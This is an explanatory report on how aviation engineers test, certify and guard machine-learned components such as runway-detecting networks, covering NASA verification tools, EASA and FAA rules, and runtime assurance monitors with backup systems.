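It outputs "left", meaning that the painted line is on the left, if *h*₁ is greater than *h*₂. Suppose that the output is "left" in all the examples where *h*₁ is on and *h*₂ is off. That suggests a contract in which σ is this pattern and P is the output "left". To prove the contract, we use the fact that the pattern occurs exactly when *a* is greater than *b*. Then *h*₁ is positive and *h*₂ is zero, so the output must be "left". The proof covers every pair of brightness values with *a* greater than *b*, including untested pairs.

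But the contract can be true even when the line is not on the left. If sunlight reflects off the left side of the runway, the network will report "left" wherever the line is. The proof establishes only what the network outputs, so someone still has to show that this output is correct for the real scenes that satisfy σ. The contract also doesn't cover inputs outside σ, so the developer needs other contracts, tests or a backup for those.

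According to Brat's slides, Prophecy's contracts apply only to ReLU networks. Scale is another problem. Durand and colleagues reviewed formal tools for neural networks in general and judged them too slow for real aerospace models and too limited to small, simple networks. Brat nevertheless saw several uses for Prophecy's contracts, including generating difficult test inputs and checking that a compressed version of a network still behaves like the original.

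SafeDNN also lets researchers analyse the whole aircraft without defining correct perception pixel by pixel. They test the network and record how often it gives each answer for each true position of the aircraft. This table, called a confusion matrix, replaces the network in their analysis of the rest of the system. They can then ask how likely the aircraft is to leave the runway, an event that is much easier to define than a correct interpretation of a picture.

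Any weakness in the test data also affects the table, though, and errors in successive pictures are unlikely to be independent. If a network is wrong on 1% of pictures and the errors are independent, the chance that five given pictures in a row are all wrong is one in ten billion. But if the errors are caused by glare that lasts several seconds, the chance could be close to 1%.

### Searching for failures

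When a proof is infeasible, NASA's other tools can search for failures efficiently. SysAI, which Yuning He developed as a new branch of MARGInS, uses earlier runs to choose the next tests. Brat's group used it to study TaxiNet with noisy data. Durand and colleagues say that SysAI needs fewer samples than random testing but requires assumptions about the shape of the failure region.

AdaStress uses reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error guided by rewards, to find the most likely sequence of events that ends in a failure. Agogino recommends it for systems that are too complex to verify formally and have too many inputs for random testing, and reports a case study in which it found previously unknown failure conditions. GE has added it to its testing tools. Like any testing, it cannot prove that no failures remain.

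### What was missing, and what NASA did next

In the 2021 talk, Brat named two problems that the tools did not solve. One was how to characterise and represent a machine-learning failure. Engineers know how a valve fails and can simulate a stuck one, but a network can give a wrong answer with nothing broken. Without a way to represent such failures, NASA's fault simulator could not show their effect on an aircraft. Brat's colleagues were building a catalogue of failures from safety reports, but had no such reports for AI-based systems.

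The other problem was that MC/DC coverage is useless for neural networks, so developers have no accepted way to tell when they have tested enough. Brat suggested taking the patterns found by Prophecy and counting how many a set of tests exercises. He planned to explore this in the summer of 2021.

Brat then managed a NASA project on longer-term research needs, with Huafeng Yu of Boeing as principal investigator and partners at Collins Aerospace, GE and three universities. Boeing and NASA's *2022 Autonomy Verification & Validation Workshop* (2022) lists the project's questions, including whether current testing is sufficient for machine-learned systems, where DO-178C falls short, and how to account for the safety that people contribute today without anyone having specified it. The organisers expected people to move from controlling aircraft to monitoring them, and more of the verification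 to happen during operation.

The resulting report, NASA 20230003734, appeared in 2023. The report describes the challenges of verifying autonomous aircraft for new kinds of local air transport and proposes research to solve them, according to the Center for Autonomy's *Autonomy Verification & Validation Roadmap and Vision 2045*, a summary from one of the university partners. It is a research plan and does not give manufacturers a method that a regulator has agreed to accept.

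NASA's programme on assuring complex autonomous systems ended with the April 2025 workshop. Brat reported tools for every stage of development and named Boeing as a user of SafeDNN and SysAI. But his slides include no accepted measure of coverage for neural networks and no standard way to represent their faults, so both problems from 2021 were apparently still open. The slides also include no example of a machine-learned component that won approval with the tools' help. SafeDNN was still in the process of becoming open source.

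### A different approach from industry

Durand and colleagues proposed a certification method for Xwing, a company developing autonomous cargo aircraft that later became part of Joby and that Brat lists as a collaborator. Their example is a network that finds the runway in camera pictures during landing. They treat it as a black box, examining only its inputs and outputs. They argue that there are too many kinds of network, changing too quickly, for regulators to certify each design from the inside, and that explaining the inner layers is useful for debugging but unnecessary for certification.

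The method starts with the operational design domain, the conditions under which the system is meant to operate. A hazard analysis then assigns the detector to level C and allows it one failure in 10,000 approaches. To keep the test fair, pictures from the same landing never appear in both the training and the certification data, which is a stricter split than dividing a single video into blocks. A separate team also keeps the certification data away from the developers.

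The company also trains the network on every runway it plans to use, which it calls "healthy" overfitting. This partly answers Brat's objection about generalisation, because conditions in service will be more like the training data, but it doesn't help with unfamiliar weather or a newly repainted runway.

Real flights alone could not show that the detector meets its target. It would take about 30,000 independent approaches without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 10,000, and the certification set came from nine flights. The researchers therefore simulated landings and used an algorithm to choose informative ones. In principle, they calculate

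P(failure) = ∑ₓ P(*x*) × F(*x*),

where *x* is a set of conditions, P(*x*) is how likely those conditions are, and F(*x*) is 1 if the detector fails and 0 if it succeeds.

In a simplified example with only two conditions, distance and angle of approach, the estimate was 0.0058, or 58 times the limit. The researchers had stopped the algorithm early to show what a developer could do after missing the target. The developer could retrain the network, or use it only within two nautical miles of the runway, where it would meet the requirement.

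This gives regulators a single number to compare with a safety target, which Prophecy's contracts do not provide. It also works with large networks. But the number depends on the simulator and on the assumed probabilities of different conditions. If low sun is twice as common as the developer thinks, and the detector tends to fail in it, the estimate is too low. A contract avoids that problem because it covers every input that satisfies σ, however rare. A developer could combine the two kinds of evidence, using proofs where they are feasible and statistics for the rest of the domain.

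### Where the rules stand in late 2026

Europe has moved furthest towards general rules. In March 2024, EASA extended its guidance to systems that act under human oversight, and on 10 November 2025 it published its first proposed regulations on trustworthy AI (EASA, 2026). Comments closed in March 2026, but Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that EASA had yet to respond to them by 10 September. EASA had also yet to publish a second proposal, which would apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation. Bailey (2025) had reported in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* that EASA planned it for 2026.

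EASA's latest draft guidance (EASA, 2026), released in June and open for comment until 12 August, covers much more than the draft Brat discussed. It adds reinforcement learning and "advanced automation", in which the human user may be absent during the operation. But Bezzecchi and colleagues write that, for approvals, EASA is initially accepting only networks trained offline on labelled data, and none at levels A or B, the two most critical.

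The FAA has started with individual projects. Collins Aerospace, for example, built a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. The function is level D, meaning a bad recommendation would have minor consequences. Collins documented the network's operating conditions, training data and test results, and the FAA approved an issue paper on how such evidence could satisfy the existing rules. In 2025, Morris and Brat doubted that any path to certification exists. The Collins project shows that their doubt is too broad for low-risk advice to a pilot, though it remains fair for critical functions. On 28 September 2026, the FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* page listed no draft policies. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a research report in the US transport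 department's repository, still called for new AI-specific standards and certification processes.

ARP6983, known in Europe as ED-324, could bring the two regulators together. G-34 is writing it with the European standards body EUROCAE, and it would do for machine learning roughly what DO-178C does for conventional software. According to SAE and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a first ballot produced about 1,800 comments, and the committee then hoped to publish in June 2026. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the document as a draft, with a target date of 31 December and supporting documents due in mid-2027. The first version will cover only offline, supervised learning at level C and below.

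Publishing the draft may not settle the matter. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA is concerned about its emphasis on the development process and wants more attention to the finished network. The agency expects developers to measure properties such as the network's expected error, its sensitivity to small changes in the input and how completely the data cover the intended conditions. A network's error rate can be measured, unlike the quality of conventional software, but Brat's objection applies here too, because the measurement is reliable only to the extent that the test data match the conditions in which the aircraft will fly.

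## Guarding an untrusted component in flight

Developers can test a network only in conditions they have thought of. If the aircraft meets other conditions in service, something else has to keep it safe. One option is to watch the network during flight and switch to a simpler, trusted system when something goes wrong. *Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products* (Brat and Pai, 2023) makes preliminary recommendations for doing this, intended to inform the FAA and industry standards. Most of the recommendations come from earlier NASA-funded work, including that of Alwyn Goodloe and Ivan Perez.

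Brat and Pai distinguish runtime monitoring, which only observes a system while it operates, from runtime assurance, which adds a response such as an alarm, a shutdown or a switch to a backup.

### The four functions

Input assurance makes sure that the monitor and the backup receive trustworthy data, and that each receives the data meant for it. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21, 2021) gives the example of a compass reading. The computer can store numbers in the billions, but a heading is valid only if it lies between 0 and 360 degrees.

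A monitor checks for signs of danger in the untrusted function's inputs, outputs or internal steps, or in the behaviour of the whole aircraft. For a network that steers an aircraft along a runway, the monitor could check that the camera picture is bright enough, that the estimated position doesn't jump ten metres between pictures, or that the aircraft is still close to the centreline.

When the monitor detects a problem, the switching logic disconnects the untrusted function and engages the backup. The backup has to keep the aircraft safe, but it can do less than the function it replaces. For example, a backup for the runway network might only steer straight and brake.

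Military aircraft already carry a system of this kind, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS). It warns the pilot when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, then takes control and steers away if the pilot doesn't respond. According to ASTM, the US Air Force has fielded such a system on its F-16s, and control returns to the pilot once the aircraft is clear of nearby terrain. The untrusted function here is the pilot, who may be disoriented or unconscious. Auto-GCAS needs data only on where the aircraft is going and where the ground is, whatever the reason the pilot failed to react. A network that estimates the aircraft's position is harder to guard.

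### What makes a guard trustworthy

A faulty guard can cause an accident by failing to act or by taking over when nothing is wrong. Brat and Pai therefore want a runtime assurance scheme to have five characteristics:

- **Simple:** it is less complex than the system it guards, and easier to specify and validate.
- **Benign:** it does what its designers intended and nothing else, and doesn't harmfully interfere with the guarded system.
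- **Realizable:** it has a valid specification that engineers can implement correctly.
- **Verifiable:** engineers can show with high confidence that the implementation is correct.
- **Dependable:** it has the qualities that its use calls for, such as reliability, availability and security.

Brat and Pai also state four principles. The guard must be highly trusted. Its level of assurance must match the worst outcome it is meant to prevent. That level must also be at least as high as the guarded system's. Even with a guard, the developer must still assure the guarded system, and on this last point they disagree with ASTM.

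They recommend making the monitor and the backup as independent as possible of the guarded system, so that whatever makes that system fail does not also disable them. The monitor must confirm that its inputs are valid. The backup must be safe to use from any viable state in which the monitor might trigger it. Braking, for instance, may be safe on an empty taxiway but not on a runway where another aircraft is about to land. Switching must also be stable, because a guard that keeps moving control back and forth between the network and the backup could make the aircraft harder to control than either would alone.

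### A taxiing example

The numbers in this example are invented. An aircraft is taxiing along a runway, and a network is steering it. The aircraft must stay within 8 m of the centreline, but it starts to drift sideways at 1 m/s. The guard needs 0.7 seconds to detect the problem and switch, and the aircraft moves another 3 m sideways before the backup stops the drift. The monitor must therefore trigger by the time the aircraft is this far from the centreline:

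8 m − (1 m/s × 0.7 s) − 3 m = 4.3 m

A fixed threshold of 4.3 m works only for drifts of up to 1 m/s. At 2 m/s, the backup would need about four times the distance, or 12 m, to straighten the aircraft's path. No position threshold would be low enough, so the monitor would also have to check the aircraft's heading and act before such a drift developed.

Suppose the monitor relies on the same camera as the network, and glare makes the network estimate that the aircraft is 1 m from the centreline when it is 5 m away. A monitor that uses the network's estimate will do nothing. One that makes its own estimate from the same image may also get it wrong. If the monitor doesn't trigger the backup, the aircraft reaches the 8 m limit three seconds later, even though the backup works.

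Satellite navigation would give the monitor an independent position estimate. If that estimate can be wrong by 1 m, the threshold has to drop from 4.3 m to 3.3 m, which means more false alarms. Suppose that in 1,000 runs that would have ended safely, the aircraft strays past 4.3 m in 5 and past 3.3 m in 30. The lower threshold then causes six times as many false alarms. Brat and Pai accept that designers may need to tolerate more false alarms from a more critical monitor, but a false alarm is itself a hazard if the backup stops the aircraft on an active runway.

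Another drawback of independence is that the monitor's separate sensors may be worse than the network's. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023), which Pai co-wrote, cites other researchers who argue for this reason that monitors should use the same inputs as the main system. In the taxiing example, sharing inputs would be a mistake. A position accurate to within 1 m in any light is more useful to the monitor than one that is usually more precise but fails when the network does.

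### Does the guarded function still need assurance?

ASTM presents runtime assurance as an alternative or complement to traditional development assurance. The standard covers functions that have not been through accepted processes such as DO-178C, including machine-learned components, car parts with a long service history, and products whose source code the aircraft maker cannot obtain. A developer could update the guarded function after certification with little change to the approval.

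This approach still demands a lot of the guard. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, a paper by engineers who worked on the standard, explain that the guard's components need the same assurance level that the guarded function would have needed. The designer must also work out where the guard is effective:

conditions covered = (conditions where a monitor works) ∩ (conditions where a backup works).

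If the monitor works in any weather but the backup works only on dry runways, the aircraft may use the network only on dry runways.

Brat and Pai reply that a developer must demonstrate the safety of the whole system, including the guarded function. Assuring that function gives a second layer of defence against unforeseen dangerous interactions. They also point out that F3269-21 itself includes a warning to designers not to use runtime assurance to make up for a poor design. In their view, the usual assurance objectives make it possible to judge whether a design is poor.

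The guarded function's quality matters, as some invented figures show. Suppose the function creates a dangerous situation once in 1,000 flight hours, and the guard fails to deal with one such situation in 10,000. If the failures are independent, there is an accident every 10 million hours on average. *Certification Aspects of Runtime Assurance for Urban Air Mobility*, by Torens, Nagarajan and colleagues, gives a limit of less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours for European air taxis in the strictest category. To meet it, the developer would have to make accidents 100 times rarer by improving the function, the guard or both. ASTM's supporters could answer that the guard is easier to improve because it is simpler. That is a good answer for Auto-GCAS, but less so for a network that interprets pictures.

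Fenn and colleagues point out that many monitors that detect unfamiliar inputs are themselves machine-learned, so they have the same assurance problem as the network. It is also hard to specify a monitor for inputs that look familiar but still make the network fail, because nobody knows about these inputs in advance. Under current processes, if the guard is at level A, the network must be at level C or higher. The guard must also detect every failure of the network in all operating conditions, and no failure of the network may disable the guard. The researchers think the last condition may be achievable, but they are unsure about the other two.

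ASTM's supporters also hope to save work. Peterson, DeVore and colleagues (2020) tested the idea on paper in a contractor report for NASA, *Run Time Assurance as an Alternate Concept to Contemporary Development Assurance Processes*. They designed the controls of an imaginary electric air taxi twice, once with conventional assurance and once with a guard around its automatic landing function. If that function went wrong, the guard would switch to simpler controls that relied on a highly trained pilot.

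| Software assurance activities | Conventional | With runtime assurance | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard case | 880 | 848 | −4% |
| Case needing more confidence | 1,024 | 983 | −4% |

A 4% saving is small, and the comparison counts activities rather than hours of work. Peterson and colleagues also found that defining the monitor's safety boundaries would take substantial effort, which they did not measure and which could easily cancel the saving. So the report is weak evidence that runtime assurance reduces the work of a first certification. The team expected a greater benefit when a developer updates the guarded function, with up to seven times fewer activities, but this figure comes from a hypothetical scenario. The report also doesn't fully support dropping assurance for the guarded function, since the landing function in the case study still had an assurance level, though a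 low one.

Brat and Pai have the better argument for networks that interpret images, because nobody can yet show that a monitor will catch all their dangerous mistakes. ASTM's approach is more convincing when trusted sensors can detect the danger whatever the function is doing, as with Auto-GCAS. But Brat and Pai do not say what level of assurance the guarded function should reach, and there is still no agreed way for machine learning to reach the higher levels. The draft standard ARP6983 could help, since its first version will cover networks at level C. Fenn and colleagues give that level as the minimum for a network inside a level A guard.

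ASTM has not changed its standard to resolve the disagreement. It still lists F3269-21, which replaced the first edition from 2017, as the active version.

### Turning requirements into monitors

Engineers can write a monitor by hand, but they may make mistakes when translating a requirement into code. NASA uses several tools to automate the translation.

Copilot is a language for describing monitors as streams, which are sequences of values over time. In the taxiing example, one stream would hold the aircraft's measured distance from the centreline, and a second would be true whenever that distance exceeded 4.3 m. Copilot turns this description into a C program that updates the streams at each time step. When the second stream becomes true, the program calls a function the engineers chose, such as the switch to the backup. The program stores only as many past values as it needs, so its memory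 use is fixed.

Ogma translates requirements written in FRET into Copilot and generates code to connect the monitor to the flight software.

R2U2 runs on board and checks formulas in temporal logic, which can express how long a condition lasts or how often it occurs. For example, an engineer may want to ignore a brief error in the aircraft's estimated heading relative to the centreline, *he*. R2U2 could raise an alarm only if

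H[2 s] (|*he*| > 10°),

which means that the estimate has been more than 10 degrees off at every moment of the last two seconds. This prevents some false alarms but takes time. Adding a two-second wait to the taxiing monitor would lower its threshold from 4.3 m to 2.3 m. R2U2 can also filter signals before checking them, and can estimate the probability of different faults.

### Monitoring a centreline-tracking network

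In *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components*, He, Schumann and Yu used R2U2 to design a monitor for a network that does the same job as TaxiNet, a centreline-tracking system. (Brat co-wrote earlier analyses of TaxiNet, but not this study.) They ran the network in a flight simulator and used SysAI to choose the aircraft's starting position and heading. A run succeeded if the aircraft stayed within a set distance of the centreline.

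Almost every run failed with a limit of 30 feet (9 m), about half succeeded at 40 feet (12 m), and all succeeded at 50 feet (15 m). SysAI deliberately tried awkward starting positions, so these results don't give failure rates for normal service. But they did reveal a weakness, because the aircraft did much worse when it started to the right of the centreline than to the left.

With the 40-foot limit, the network performed well only between about 9 a.m. and 1 p.m. Pictures taken earlier were darker than those it had trained on, and by 3 p.m. the aircraft's own shadow was in view. A monitor can detect this risk with a clock, which glare does not affect.

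He and colleagues then simulated dirt on the lens as a black square. In many positions the square made little difference, but near the horizon or close to the front wheel it could make the network fail. They designed the monitor to compare the position of any dirt with a map of these sensitive areas, so that it wouldn't shut the network down over a harmless spot.

The study shows how to find sensible limits for a monitor, but it does not report how many failures the monitor caught or how many false alarms it raised. The design is also less independent than Brat and Pai recommend. Of the 11 signals that R2U2 used, two were the network's own estimates and three described the camera picture. A more realistic study would add other sources, such as GPS and runway maps, according to He and colleagues.

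In a follow-up paper, *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, He and Schumann gave the monitor a choice of two networks and a trusted backup. One network performed worse overall but coped better with dirt, so the monitor would switch to it when dirt covered a sensitive area. To prevent rapid switching, one of their rules requires poor picture quality to last for 10 seconds and the second network to have been inactive for 20 seconds. Such a delay may be reasonable when both networks are still safe, but it would be far too long for the switch to the backup in the taxiing example, since the aircraft would drift 10 m. He and Schumann left the problem of harmful jolts during switching to future work.

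### Proving that the monitor is correct

With Copilot, engineers don't have to write a monitor's C code by hand, but Copilot itself can contain errors. Scott, Perez and colleagues built CopilotVerifier to check each program Copilot generates (*Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)*, 2025). The tool tries to prove that the program behaves exactly as specified in its Copilot description.

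The proof works much like induction. CopilotVerifier shows that the description and the program start with matching values. It then shows that if their values match at any step, they match at the next, and that both call the same functions with the same data. For a thermostat that averages the last five temperatures, this takes 5 small proofs for the starting values and 44 for the step. The 44 include checks that the program never reads outside its arrays, the kind of error IKOS looks for.

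The tool found several bugs in Copilot, which its developers have since fixed. Some generated programs could access memory unsafely. In another bug, a function that gives the sign of a number returned 1 for zero instead of 0. A monitor with that bug could have treated an aircraft exactly on the centreline as being to one side of it.

CopilotVerifier cannot check whether the description is right. If an engineer typed 5.3 m instead of 4.3 m, it would prove that the program triggers at 5.3 m. Its proofs also depend on other software, including the compiler, and on the assumption that the function the monitor calls does not corrupt the monitor's memory. By default, it checks that the description and the program perform the same operations on fractional numbers in the same order, but does not analyse the results.

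NASA Langley has flown drones with monitors that CopilotVerifier had checked. One purpose of the monitors was to warn of dangerous mode changes, such as switching to autopilot without a GPS signal. The team supplemented the proof with randomised tests to look for crashes in the monitors and check that they stayed within their time and memory limits.
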